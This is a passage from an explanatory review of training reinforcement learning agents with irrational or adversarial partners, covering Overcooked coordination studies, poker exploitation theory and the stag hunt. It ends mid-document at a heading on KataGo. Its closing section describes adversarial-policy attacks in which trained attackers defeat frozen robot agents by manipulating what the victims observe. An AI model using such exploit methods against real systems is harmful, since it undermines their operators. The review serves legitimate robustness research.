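# Training reinforcement learning agents with irrational or adversarial partners

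## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, through reward. The agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical score for the results, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents share one environment, such as a team game, road traffic or a warehouse full of robots. An agent trained this way often does well with the agents it trained alongside but badly with others.

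One proposed remedy is to train the agent with partners that make mistakes, act spitefully or have learned to make it fail, in the hope that it will then cope with whatever it meets later. The remedy works only if the agent does better with partners it has not trained with and keeps most of its skill with partners that play well.

### How an agent comes to depend on its partners

The agent learns a policy, the rule by which it picks an action from what it has observed. In deep reinforcement learning, the rule is a neural network whose first actions are close to random. The agent plays many rounds, called episodes, while a learning algorithm identifies which actions preceded more reward than usual and makes the network slightly more likely to choose them. After millions of steps, the policy fits its environment closely.

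Other agents are part of what it fits. The ego agent is the agent under training and test, and a partner is any other agent in the game (an opponent, where interests clash). Suppose the ego agent takes action *a* in state *s* while its partner takes action *b*. The rules of the game then give a probability T(s′ | s, a, b) for each possible next state s′. The ego agent has no control over *b*, so with a partner whose policy is σ it faces an average over that partner's habits:

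P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b σ(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b)

This is why *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021) describes the other agents as "part of the environment" from the learner's perspective. The learning algorithm treats a partner that always circles the room clockwise as a fixed feature of the room, like a wall.

V(π, σ) is the average reward that policy π earns with partner σ. A best response to σ is a policy that earns the highest possible average reward with σ, and the regret of π with σ is that highest reward minus V(π, σ). The same policy can have zero regret with one partner and high regret with another.

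*(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) surveyed the literature and found that the field has no agreed meaning for "rational". A perfectly rational agent maximises expected utility with every action, which few environments allow. A boundedly rational agent settles for a choice that is good enough given its limited time and knowledge. For games, a narrower definition is workable, in which a partner is rational if its policy is a best response to some policy the other side could sensibly play. An irrational partner acts against its own reward, whether from noise, lack of skill, bias or a goal from outside the game.

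The simplest way to get training partners is to use the agent itself. In self-play, an agent trains with copies of itself or, in a looser sense of the term, with partners trained alongside it. Versions of this method produced programs that beat human experts at Go and StarCraft. But copies tend to behave alike, and Strouse, McKee and colleagues write in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* that self-play and related methods produce agents that overfit to their training partners. The standard check for this is cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. If agents from two runs of the same method cannot work together, there is little reason to expect them to work well with an unfamiliar agent, and even less with a person.

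How much this matters depends on the game. In a zero-sum game, such as Go, one side's gain is the other's loss. In a common-payoff game, everyone receives the same reward, like two cooks paid jointly for each soup. In a mixed-motive game, interests are partly shared. The usual example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version in Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020), two cooperators lose 1 each, two defectors lose 2 each, and a lone defector loses nothing while the other player loses 3. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues expected much research to stay with pure common interest, and in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) they urged more work on mixed motives, where trust, deception and commitment become problems.

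*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two small game trees to show why a partner's mistakes are worse for an agent than an opponent's. In the first, a zero-sum game, the agent plans for the worst and picks a branch that gives it at least 3. The human opponent blunders, and the agent gets 7. In the second, a common-payoff game, the agent picks the branch that leads to 8 if the human coordinates. The human errs, and both get 1, the worst result on the tree.

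### The kitchen experiments

Carroll and colleagues tested the point in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, which became the field's most familiar test bed. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup on a plate and serve it. Each soup earns both cooks 20 points, and an episode lasts 400 steps. There are five layouts. In Cramped Room, the main challenge is to avoid colliding, and in Coordination Ring, the cooks share a single loop of floor. Forced Coordination separates them so that neither can finish a soup alone. Counter Circuit favours passing onions over a counter instead of carrying them round, and Asymmetric Advantages gives each cook an advantage in a different part of the job.

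To build human-like partners, the researchers recorded roughly 16 games per kitchen, played by pairs of people, and trained a network to predict a person's next action from the state of the game. This technique is called behaviour cloning. They split the recordings and built two models, one available for training and one, the human proxy, for testing only. A held-out partner is one that designers keep out of training in this way. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) still uses these recordings, splitting them 70 to 30 for the same purpose.

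Self-play agents excelled when paired with copies of themselves, but they struggled with the human proxy even to match how well the plain imitation model did with the same partner. Agents from population-based training, in which three agents learned alongside one another, had the same trouble. An agent trained with the first human model as its partner did far better.

Part of the drop was unavoidable because the proxy is a weaker cook than a self-play agent. To measure that part, Carroll and colleagues trained another agent directly with the proxy, approximating a best response to it. That agent and the proxy scored less than two self-play agents do together, and this difference is the unavoidable part of the drop. But they scored well above a self-play agent paired with the same proxy. This second gap is regret, the part of the drop that better training could recover.

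Sixty people recruited online then played all five kitchens, each with one type of agent. The agent trained with a human model again earned significantly more than the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-trained one (p < .01), though the gap was smaller than with the proxy. In Coordination Ring, the self-play agents tended to accept movement in only one direction, clockwise or anticlockwise, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. Carroll and colleagues guess that the gap narrowed because people work out an agent's quirks during a game, which the proxy cannot do. The proxy also sometimes got stuck, so the researchers made it take a random action after three steps in one place. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) lists the small set of recordings behind such models among the obstacles to comparing results.

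*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) reports precise scores for the same five kitchens. The researchers trained ten self-play agents separately, then paired each with all the others. The strangers are competent, since each scores well with its own copy. The researchers also trained ten agents with changed starting positions. They played every pairing of the agents, saved every tenth state, and began later self-play episodes from those states, so no agent ever trained with a different agent.

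| Kitchen | Ordinary training: with copies | Ordinary training: with strangers | Varied starts: with copies | Varied starts: with strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Ordinary self-play agents lost, on average, nearly two thirds of their score in Counter Circuit and over half in Coordination Ring, though some pairs did well and others failed outright. The loss in a given kitchen also varies between studies. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports steeper falls for its own plain self-play agents, from 287 to 41 in Coordination Ring and from 158 to 32 in Counter Circuit. It also reports a fall from 253 to 187 in Cramped Room, where Gessler and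 colleagues saw almost none.

In the right-hand columns, much of the failure disappears once agents have seen the situations that strangers create, even if they have never seen a stranger. Carroll and colleagues had considered whether unfamiliar situations caused the failure and thought it unlikely, partly because population training did not help, but they proposed training one agent on arbitrary kitchens to check. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) followed up by training a single policy across a huge range of generated kitchens, and found that varying the kitchens gave better cross-play results than varying the partners. So an agent that improves after training with a clumsy partner may have benefited mostly from unfamiliar situations, such as plates left in odd places, and little from the partner's character.

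Gessler and colleagues describe a toy game in which the remedy works perfectly for this reason. One player sees a cat or a dog and presses any of several buttons, each of which lights an odd- or even-numbered bulb depending on the animal. The other player sees the bulb and guesses the animal. Guessers trained in self-play learn only the buttons their own partner uses and fail with new partners. A guesser trained with a partner that presses buttons at random scores perfectly with every partner. It gives up nothing, because in this game the same way of guessing is best whoever presses the button, which is not true of most games.

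### A change of partner and a change of environment

Partner shift means that the other agents behave differently in deployment than they did in training. In the formula above, σ changes and T stays the same. Much of the work on "robust" multi-agent learning is instead about changes in the rules or physics, whether or not the partners change.

For example, *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (Qu, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) trains teams for tasks such as controlling heating and cooling in buildings, where a simulator never quite matches the real environment. The method trains the team for the worst case in a set of possible transition rules around the simulator's. If the real environment's rules are in that set, the team's estimate of its reward is a guaranteed lower bound on the reward it would actually get. *Interactive Distributionally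 Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2026) applies the same worst-case idea to games in which each agent has its own reward and its own set of possible rules.

The two kinds of shift can look alike to the ego agent because both alter P. However, making the set of rules wide enough to cover strange partners would also include events that no partner could cause, and the agent would become overly cautious, guarding against dangers that do not exist. A partner also has habits that the agent can discover during play, while a faulty simulator does not. For this reason, Knott and colleagues treat the partner's policy as a hidden part of the state, and an agent can pass some of their tests only if it remembers what its partner has been doing.

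### Five kinds of bad partner

In a kitchen where two onions are already in the pot and the ego agent is carrying the third, a good partner would fetch a plate.

A noisy partner has the right goal and usually fetches the plate, but at some fraction of steps it acts at random. It may turn the wrong way, or put the plate down on a counter and have to go back for it.

An unskilled partner has never learned that soup needs a plate, so it brings a fourth onion and stands with it beside a full pot. An early, half-trained copy of a good player behaves like this. Its errors follow a pattern, so the ego agent can learn to plate the soup itself.

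A biased partner may be competent but has a preference that the score does not reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and picks up only tomatoes, in a version of the game that accepts both onion soup and tomato soup. An agent trained with a varied pool of self-play partners ignored this preference and added onions to the person's tomato soup, which made it worthless.

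Spite requires separate scores. If both cooks receive the same points, neither can hurt the other without being hurt equally, so spite can't be distinguished from simple destructiveness. Suppose instead that each cook earns points for the soups it serves. A spiteful partner gives up points of its own to make the ego agent lose some, for example by leaving its own finished soup on the counter to take the plate the ego agent needs. An ego agent trained with such a partner may become spiteful too.

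An adversarial partner is trained to make the ego agent fail. If it is rewarded for the ego agent's low score, it can stand on the serving spot for the whole episode. This is sabotage, and the ego agent can learn nothing from it. If the partner is instead rewarded for the ego agent's regret, blocking the spot gains it nothing, because even a best response would score zero. It does better by walking the ring in whichever direction the ego agent handles badly.

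Real people do some of this too. Carroll and colleagues noticed that many participants ignored the cooking and got in the agent's way, apparently to see where it would break. They removed a total of 41 games, counting both these and broken recordings. With the removed games included, the human-trained agent's advantage over self-play narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .06).

An adversary finds only the weaknesses that its reward and the game allow it to look for. In a research agenda, Clifton asks whether ordinary adversarial training would uncover failures of cooperation, such as a tendency to make destructive threats, or whether finding them would take specialised techniques. Such threats cannot arise in a kitchen game where the players share one score.

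### Two quantities to watch

Performance with unfamiliar partners is the reward an agent earns with partners it didn't train with, including hostile ones. The drop in reward with rational partners is how much training with irrational or adversarial partners reduces the reward an agent earns with partners that play well. To measure this drop, researchers need a second agent that trained without the irrational or adversarial partners, and they need to test both agents with the same partners that play well.

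A single average can hide both the gain with bad partners and the loss with good ones. Suppose an agent scores 200 points with good partners and 20 with bad ones, and after training with bad partners it scores 185 and 155. If nine in ten test partners are good, the average is 182 both before and after training, even though the agent gained 135 points with bad partners and lost 15 with good ones. If half the test partners are good, the average rises from 110 to 170, and the same training looks very successful.

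Knott and colleagues wrote tests for Overcooked modelled on the unit tests of software engineering. Each test put the agent in a specific situation with an obvious right move: its partner might stand still, act at random, block the onion supply or insist on delivering the soup it was holding. No agent trained by deep reinforcement learning scored above 65%. A hand-designed planning agent scored 86% on tests about unusual states and 95% on partner tests that required no memory, so the tests were not impossibly hard. Training from more varied states raised the learned agents' test scores but lowered their average reward in validation.

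Gessler and colleagues used a similar intervention and saw no such loss. Their agents' scores with copies held steady in three kitchens and rose in the other two. But the measurements differ, and a copy is familiar as well as competent, so a good score with copies cannot establish that an agent has kept its skill with competent strangers.

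## What game theory predicts

Whether training with bad partners makes an agent perform worse with good ones depends on the game. In a two-player zero-sum game, some policy guarantees a minimum average result against every opponent, and an agent trained against weak opponents can give up part of that guarantee to win more against them. When the players share a goal, an agent that relies on its partner has no such guarantee.

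### The minimax guarantee

In a zero-sum game, the opponent's reward is −V(π, σ), so the worst opponent for policy π is the one that makes V(π, σ) smallest. A minimax policy makes this worst case as good as possible (some authors call it maximin). By von Neumann's minimax theorem, if both players may randomise, it makes no difference who commits first:

max_π min_σ V(π, σ) = min_σ max_π V(π, σ) = v

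An agent with a minimax policy earns at least v, the value of the game, on average against any opponent. Two minimax policies facing each other form a Nash equilibrium, meaning each is a best response to the other.

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, the game's value v is 0 and the minimax policy plays each move a third of the time. Against an opponent that plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each, the minimax policy still earns 0 on average. An agent that always played paper would earn 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 per round against this opponent, but it would lose 1 per round to one that noticed and switched to scissors. A policy's exploitability is the gap between v and its worst-case average score, which is 0 for the minimax policy and 1 for always playing paper.

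An Alignment Forum post, *why you should minimax in two player zero sum games*, argues for playing minimax on the assumption that the opponent will have accurate beliefs and act well on them, whatever the agent does. Against such an opponent, every policy earns only its worst case, so the agent should choose the policy with the best worst case. The argument doesn't apply to a weak opponent who will never notice anything, against whom minimax gives up a quarter of a point per round.

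Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, measured both sides of this trade-off in two-player limit Texas Hold'em. They recorded seven poker programs, typically for 5 million hands each, counted how often each program took each action in each type of situation, and computed a best response to the resulting model. They did not use reinforcement learning, but an agent that learns against one fixed opponent also approximates a best response to that opponent. They expressed winnings in millibets per hand; a player who always folds loses 750.

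One of the seven, A60, was a failed earlier experiment and a terrible player. The best response to A60 won 2,170 from it but lost to every other program. The best responses to the other six programs all lost to A60, even though a near-equilibrium program called CFR5 beat it by 93. Specialising against one weak opponent evidently did not make a program good against weak opponents in general. Small differences between opponents also mattered. S1239 and S1399 came from the same method and differed only in how long it had run, but the best response to S1399 won 75 from S1239, compared with 106 for the best response to S1239 itself.

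### Restricted Nash response

Johanson and colleagues' remedy was to trust the model only partly. In a restricted Nash response, the opponent follows a fixed model σ_fix with probability p and is otherwise free to do whatever hurts the agent most. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes this as a game that opens with a chance move only the opponent can see. On one outcome, a script plays the opponent's side, and on the other the opponent plays for itself. The agent doesn't know which it is facing and needs one policy for both. In a zero-sum game, that policy maximises

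p · V(π, σ_fix) + (1 − p) · min_σ V(π, σ)

The policy is the minimax policy when p = 0 and a best response to the opponent model when p = 1. As p rises, the policy wins more from the modelled opponent but becomes more exploitable.

Johanson and colleagues proved that no policy with the same exploitability as the restricted Nash response, or less, wins more from the model. If one did, it would also do at least as well on the worst-case term of the formula, so its total would be higher, but the restricted Nash response already has the highest total. An older method by McCracken and Bowling searches directly for the best policy within a limit on exploitability, but it was too slow for games much bigger than rock-paper-scissors.

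The formula also limits how exploitable the agent can be. A minimax policy scores at least v on both terms, so the restricted Nash response must do at least as well in total. Its exploitability is therefore at most p/(1 − p) times what it gains over v against the model. At p = 0.5, the agent risks no more than it stands to gain, while at p = 0.9 it may risk up to nine times as much.

The actual risk can be far below this limit. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) found that, against one opponent in Leduc hold'em, a very small poker game, p = 0.5 captured 46% of a best response's gain with 6% of its exploitability. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) tested an approximate version of the method that searches the game tree only to a limited depth. At p = 0.5, exploitability rarely reached a tenth of the gain,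 but it could exceed the gain when the opponent was close to optimal and there was little to win.

This suggests training the agent against a fixed weak opponent in a share p of episodes, and in the rest against an opponent that keeps learning to beat it.

Johanson and colleagues chose p for each of their seven opponents so that exploitability was near 100 millibets, then reran the tournament. The table gives winnings in millibets per hand. CFR5 represents a rational opponent and breaks even against itself.

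| Opponent modelled | Best response: against that opponent | Best response: against CFR5 | Restricted Nash response: against that opponent | Restricted Nash response: against CFR5 | CFR5 against that opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A60 | 2,170 | −620 | 582 | −45 | 93 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −331 | 293 | −29 | 41 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | −97 | 234 | −28 | 123 |
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −210 | 85 | −23 | 36 |
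| S1399 | 118 | −109 | 112 | −24 | 68 |
| S1239 | 106 | −87 | 111 | −20 | 70 |
| S2298 | 33 | −41 | 31 | −11 | 17 |

The restricted responses lost between 11 and 45 millibets against CFR5, the near-equilibrium program, but won considerably more than CFR5 did from the opponents they had modelled. Against the seven programs it had not modelled, each response earned less on average than CFR5 did. In three cases the shortfall was under 5 millibets, too little to count, but the response to A60 averaged about 7 millibets while CFR5 averaged 51.

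The program did better against unfamiliar opponents only when it could choose among several responses during a match. The researchers gave it four restricted Nash responses and a learning rule that favoured whichever was winning. In matches of 1,000 hands against two competition programs of unknown design, this mixture won more than a near-equilibrium program did. A mixture of four best responses with the same learning rule did poorly. The test included only two unfamiliar opponents, but it suggests that the gain required both responses that are robust to a wrong opponent model and a way to switch between them.

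### Safe exploitation

A restricted Nash response accepts some risk. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, worked out when an agent can deviate from equilibrium and risk nothing, in the sense that its expected total never falls below what minimax play would guarantee. They had earlier conjectured that this was impossible, according to Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, who also restate the condition. The game must have an equilibrium policy π* to which the opponent's policy σ is not a best response, so that

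V(π*, σ) > v

An opponent that meets this condition loses something even to an agent that plays it safe. Ganzfried and Sandholm call the loss a gift.

Many mistakes are not gifts, meaning they don't raise the payoff of an agent playing its equilibrium strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, every move does equally well against an agent that plays each a third of the time, so that agent gains nothing when its opponent favours rock, and no agent can exploit the opponent without risk. If the opponent also had a fourth move that lost to the other three, playing it once would give the agent 1 in a game worth 0. The agent could then risk playing paper in the next round, since it would lose at most the 1 it had won.

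The algorithms keep a running tally, k, which starts at zero. After each round,

k ← k + V(π_t, b_t) − v

where π_t is the agent's policy in round t and b_t is what the opponent did. The agent may use any policy whose exploitability is no greater than k. If it takes a risk and the opponent punishes it, k falls. The tally uses the agent's whole policy and not the move it happened to draw, so a lucky win at rock-paper-scissors adds nothing. In poker, a single hand reveals only a little of the opponent's policy. The tally then credits the opponent with the best possible play in every situation that did not arise, which undercounts the gifts but keeps the guarantee sound.

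All this requires an exact equilibrium, which is infeasible to compute in large games. Two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em, for example, has about 10^161 decision points. Jeary and Turrini replace v with the worst-case value of the agent's existing policy, so that exploiting an opponent doesn't lower the agent's guarantee. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) similarly relaxes the standard, requiring only that adapting to an opponent not make the agent more exploitable.

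Li and Huang set a fixed limit on their agent's exploitability. The agent counts the opponent's actions and treats a frequency as a weakness only when a statistical test indicates that it differs from the equilibrium frequency by more than 0.10. The test allows at most a 5% chance of any false alarm in the whole match. The agent then computes a restricted Nash response to the smallest deviation that fits the data, calculates that response's exact exploitability, and plays it only if the exploitability is within the limit. If the agent has misjudged its opponent, it may win less, but its expected loss stays within the limit.

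Across 24 scripted Leduc opponents, this agent earned 6.2 times as much as one that waited for firm evidence and then exploited fully. Half the opponents made small errors in many places, and the waiting agent never tried to exploit any of these in a match of the main length. A simple blend of equilibrium play and a best response, built from the same observations, had an exploitability 13.6 times the budget. In a larger version of Leduc, short matches often ended before the first agent had confirmed any weakness. The exact exploitability check works only in games small enough to search completely.

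A learned agent can behave similarly, but without a guarantee. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) trained a poker agent to exploit weak opponents. In Leduc poker, both this agent and a baseline that did worse against weak opponents came close to breaking even with an equilibrium player. Learning to exploit therefore didn't obviously hurt the agent's results against a rational opponent, at least in that game.

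### When the players share a goal

In a simplified version of the ring-shaped kitchen, each cook chooses once whether to walk clockwise or anticlockwise. If they choose the same direction, each earns 1, and if they choose differently, they collide and earn 0. Both walking clockwise is one equilibrium, and both walking anticlockwise is another. An agent that always walks clockwise earns 1 with a clockwise partner and 0 with an anticlockwise one, who may be just as competent. This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because a player's strategy from one equilibrium earns the same value against the opponent's strategy from any other equilibrium.

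The agent could instead choose its direction by coin toss. This maximin policy guarantees an average of 1/2 with any partner, which is half of what two coordinated cooks earn. In *Safe Equilibrium*, Ganzfried (2022) argues that the same two problems arise in games generally: equilibrium play can earn extremely little if the other players are irrational or follow a different equilibrium, and maximin play is far too cautious.

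Planning for the worst case also makes less sense when the players' interests overlap, because an opponent may have to give up some of its own payoff to cause it. *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* (Damer and Gini, 2017) uses a five-move version of rock-paper-scissors in which some pairs of moves give both players a bonus and others give both a penalty. An agent that expects Rock does best with the move called Spock, which earns it 1.5 if it is right. A self-interested opponent who anticipates Spock plays Paper, which earns the opponent 1.5 and leaves the agent with −0.5. A spiteful opponent plays Lizard, which lowers the agent's payoff to −1.5 but earns the opponent only 0.5, a full point less than Paper. In a zero-sum game, the move that is best for the opponent is also the one that hurts the agent most, so the two opponents would play the same way. Because they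 can differ in a general-sum game, the paper's method has separate settings for guarding against self-interest and spite.

Planning for the worst case sometimes doesn't help an agent choose a policy. Damer and Gini describe an opponent with a punishing move that gives the agent a bad result whatever it does. A cook who stands on the serving spot all day would have a similar effect. Every policy then has the same worst case, so even a reckless one counts as safe. Zhang and Morsky (2024), in *A maximin based, linear programming approach to worst-case scenario control*, still see a use for worst-case planning outside zero-sum games, chiefly when a player doubts the other's rationality and must avoid an unacceptable loss.

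The stag hunt is useful for working out how much reward a cautious player gives up. Two hunters separately choose to hunt stag or hare. If both hunt stag, each earns 4. A hunter who hunts stag alone earns 0, and a hunter who hunts hare earns 3 whatever the other does. Both hunters do best at the same outcome, though this is not strictly a common-payoff game because their rewards sometimes differ. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare.

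### Two models of error

Game theorists have two standard ways to describe a player who errs. The economist Reinhard Selten proposed trembling-hand perfection in 1975. A partner who intends to follow σ occasionally slips, so that its actual behaviour is

σ_k(b) = (1 − ε_k) · σ(b) + ε_k · τ_k(b)

Here ε_k is the chance of a slip, and τ_k gives every action positive probability. An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if, for some sequence of slips with ε_k shrinking to zero, each player's policy is a best response to the other's policy with slips included, for every k.

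The trembling-hand test removes equilibria that depend on the partner never making a mistake. Suppose two players earn 1 each if both press A and nothing otherwise. Both pressing B is an equilibrium, since neither can gain by switching alone. But if the partner might press A by mistake, pressing A is better. B is a weakly dominated action, meaning that it is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. In *Iterated Weak Dominance*, Schulte connects trembling-hand equilibrium with the advice to avoid such actions.

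In the stag hunt, the test removes neither equilibrium, because a very small chance of error is no reason to abandon either stag or hare. Selten's definition helps to choose among equilibria, but because its errors shrink to zero, it is little help with a partner who errs one time in ten. Training with a partner that takes a random action at a fixed rate is closer to holding ε fixed, so the size of ε matters. If ε is now the chance that a partner who means to hunt stag hunts hare by mistake, hunting stag with that partner earns 4(1 − ε) on average, which beats the 3 from hunting hare only while ε is below 1/4.

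Selten's slips need not depend on what they cost. In the quantal response model, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey developed in 1995, costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. If U(b) is the reward the partner expects from action b, the usual form of the model is

σ(b) = exp(λU(b)) / Σ_b′ exp(λU(b′))

At λ = 0 the partner chooses at random, and as λ grows its choices approach a best response. In a quantal response equilibrium, both players behave this way, and each accounts for the other's errors when calculating its expected rewards.

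Suppose the agent always hunts stag and the partner knows it. The partner compares 4 with 3 and hunts hare with probability 1/(1 + e^λ). This stays below 1/4 as long as λ is above about 1.1, so the agent can tolerate a fairly erratic partner. If both players err, the result is much worse. Let x be the probability that each of them hunts stag. Then stag is worth 4x, and an equilibrium has to satisfy

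x = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(4x − 3)))

At λ = 5, one solution has both players hunting stag about 99% of the time. Below a λ of roughly 3.6, the only remaining solution has them mostly hunting hare. At λ = 1, they hunt stag about 6% of the time. Each player's errors make stag less attractive to the other, who then hunts it less, which makes it less attractive to the first player in turn. An agent that makes few errors can therefore sustain cooperation with a partner whose error rate would end cooperation if both players shared it.

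Neither model fits a biased partner very well. Someone who dislikes onions will avoid them every time, even when this loses many points, and adding noise does not reproduce that behavior.

### The cost of caution in the stag hunt

Suppose a fraction q of the training partners always hunt hare and the rest always hunt stag. The stag hunters are good partners and the hare hunters are bad ones, but hunting hare is not irrational in the game-theoretic sense, because it is the best response to a partner who hunts hare.

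In a single round with an unknown partner, hunting stag earns 4(1 − q) on average and hunting hare earns 3. An agent that maximises its average reward therefore hunts hare when q exceeds 1/4. Randomising between the two doesn't help, because the average reward then lies between those of the two options. If q was 1/2 in training, the agent learns to hunt hare. If it then meets only good partners, it earns 3 per round instead of the 4 it could have earned by hunting stag, for as long as they play.

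Next, let the agent play n rounds with the same partner and remember what happened. It starts with stag and switches permanently to hare after one disappointment. With a stag hunter it earns 4n. With a hare hunter it earns nothing in the first round and 3 in each of the others. Its average is

4n(1 − q) + 3(n − 1)q = 4n − (n + 3)q

Always hunting hare earns 3n. The switching agent does better as long as q < n/(n + 3). For a single round this gives 1/4 again. For ten rounds it gives about 0.77, and for a hundred about 0.97. The totals for ten rounds are:

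| Policy | With a stag hunter | With a hare hunter | Average at q = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stag | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| Always hare | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Stag until the first disappointment | 40 | 27 | 33.5 |

An agent that always hunts hare has fixed robustness, meaning that it plays the same way with every partner and does tolerably even with the worst. The switching agent has adaptive robustness because its actions depend on what its partner has done. It loses nothing with good partners and 3 points in total with bad ones. A designer could replace average reward with another criterion, such as the smallest worst-case regret over partners or the low variability that a risk-averse equilibrium favours, but a fixed policy would still have to treat both partners alike.

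So how much the agent loses with good partners depends on whether it can tell partners apart, unless one way of playing is best with all of them, as it was for the player who guessed cat or dog from a light bulb. Telling partners apart is often hard. Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, judges that opponent modelling has had quite limited success so far in imperfect-information games. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi note that existing techniques often need restrictive assumptions about the agent they model, and that methods built for adversarial settings may not suit cooperation with irrational agents. In the stag hunt, one round is enough to tell partners apart only because the partners are so simple.

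The switching agent does worse than one that always hunts stag when a good partner occasionally slips. If the partner hunts hare by mistake in 5% of rounds, an agent that always hunts stag earns 38 on average over ten rounds, and the switching agent earns about 36.4. Over a hundred rounds the figures are 380 and about 316, because the partner eventually slips and the switching agent hunts hare from then on. Switching only after the partner hunts hare twice in a row would mostly solve this, but the agent would then lose 6 points instead of 3 with a partner that always hunts hare.

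The calculation also assumes that partners do not react to the agent. A partner might instead hunt hare in the first round and then copy the agent's previous move. The switching agent hunts stag once, gets nothing, classifies the partner as bad, and changes to hare. The partner hunts stag in the second round, but the agent is now hunting hare, so the partner goes back to hare as well. Over ten rounds the agent earns 27, but it would have earned 36 if it had kept hunting stag.

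The result also depends on whether the agent can see its partner's choice while hunting hare itself. If it can, it can hunt hare in the first round and match the partner afterwards. Over ten rounds this earns 39 with a stag hunter and 30 with a hare hunter, an average of 34.5 at q = 1/2, which is better than starting with stag. Training for average reward would then produce an agent that loses 1 point in total with each good partner, while starting with stag would lose none. In many real tasks, however, an agent can find out whether a partner is reliable only by relying on it.

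In the stag hunt, an agent loses little when it first trusts a bad partner. Let L be that loss compared with hunting hare, q the probability that the partner is bad, and n the number of rounds. If cooperation gains 1 point per round, starting with trust is worthwhile only if q < n/(n + L). With L = 3 and n = 10, the limit is 0.77. With L = 100, it drops to about 0.09, so an agent that expects one bad partner in ten should hunt hare from the start, even though it gives up a point per round with the other nine.

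## Experiments in zero-sum games: training against opponents built to exploit

Nobody can compute a minimax policy for a game as large as Go or StarCraft. Researchers usually train agents through self-play instead, hoping that an opponent that improves at the same rate will expose most of the agent's weaknesses. They can test this by training a new opponent solely to beat the finished agent. They can then train the agent against that opponent and see whether any weaknesses it exploited go away.

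### Finding an adversarial policy

The search starts by freezing the policy π of the agent, which papers on this subject call the victim. The victim is then a fixed part of the environment for the new opponent, the attacker, so the attacker can learn with any standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

The attacker typically earns a reward for winning and a penalty for anything else. It needs to play against the victim many times but does not need access to the victim's network weights.

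Training pushes the attacker towards the policy σ that makes V(π, σ) smallest, which is the worst case that a minimax policy guards against. A learned attacker rarely reaches that policy, so its win rate is only a lower bound on how exploitable the victim is. Even if it fails, a better attacker might succeed.

### Robots that fall over

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained agents to attack simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play. The attackers trained for 20 million time steps, whereas the victims had trained for between 680 million and 1,360 million against old versions of their opponents.

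In the game You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to cross a line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. The ordinary blocker that came with the runner won 47% of games. The attacker won 86% without ever standing up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without any contact. In a penalty shootout, the attacker played goalkeeper and also won from the ground. In sumo wrestling, where a player that falls loses at once, the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but against two other victims the attacker won only 62% and 45%, less often than ordinary opponents did.

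Self-play evidently had not brought the runner and the ordinary blocker to an equilibrium, because at equilibrium no other blocker could have won more than 47% of games against that runner.

To find out how the attack worked, the researchers hid the blocker's movements from the runner by feeding it a fixed, typical position for the blocker's body. The runner then beat the attacker in 99% of games, which showed that the attacker had been winning by influencing what the runner saw. The runner did worse than before against the ordinary blocker, which now won 78% of games. Attacks were also much weaker on four-legged robots, whose opponents have fewer joints to observe.

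Unfamiliar situations explained much of the failure in the kitchen experiments, but most victims here could cope with strange opponents that nobody had optimised against them. In You Shall Not Pass and sumo, an opponent that moved at random and one that did not move at all each won less than 1% of games. The random opponent did this badly even though it produced activity in the victim's network almost as unusual as the attacker did. Only in the penalty shootout did these opponents do well, winning 30% to 50% of games.

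Gleave and colleagues then trained two versions of the runner further, one against the attacker alone and the other against either the attacker or the ordinary blocker, picked at random for each episode. Both versions cut the attacker's win rate from 87% to around 10%. But new attackers trained against these two runners won at least as often as the original attacker had, and they also beat the original runner.

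The new attackers won differently, by lying flat and tripping the runner, which requires touching it. Gleave and colleagues took this as a sign that the training had stopped attacks based on confusion from working, and suggested that many more rounds might protect against a wide range of attackers. The experiment covered only a single repetition in one game, which is not enough to settle this.

### The attack on KataGo

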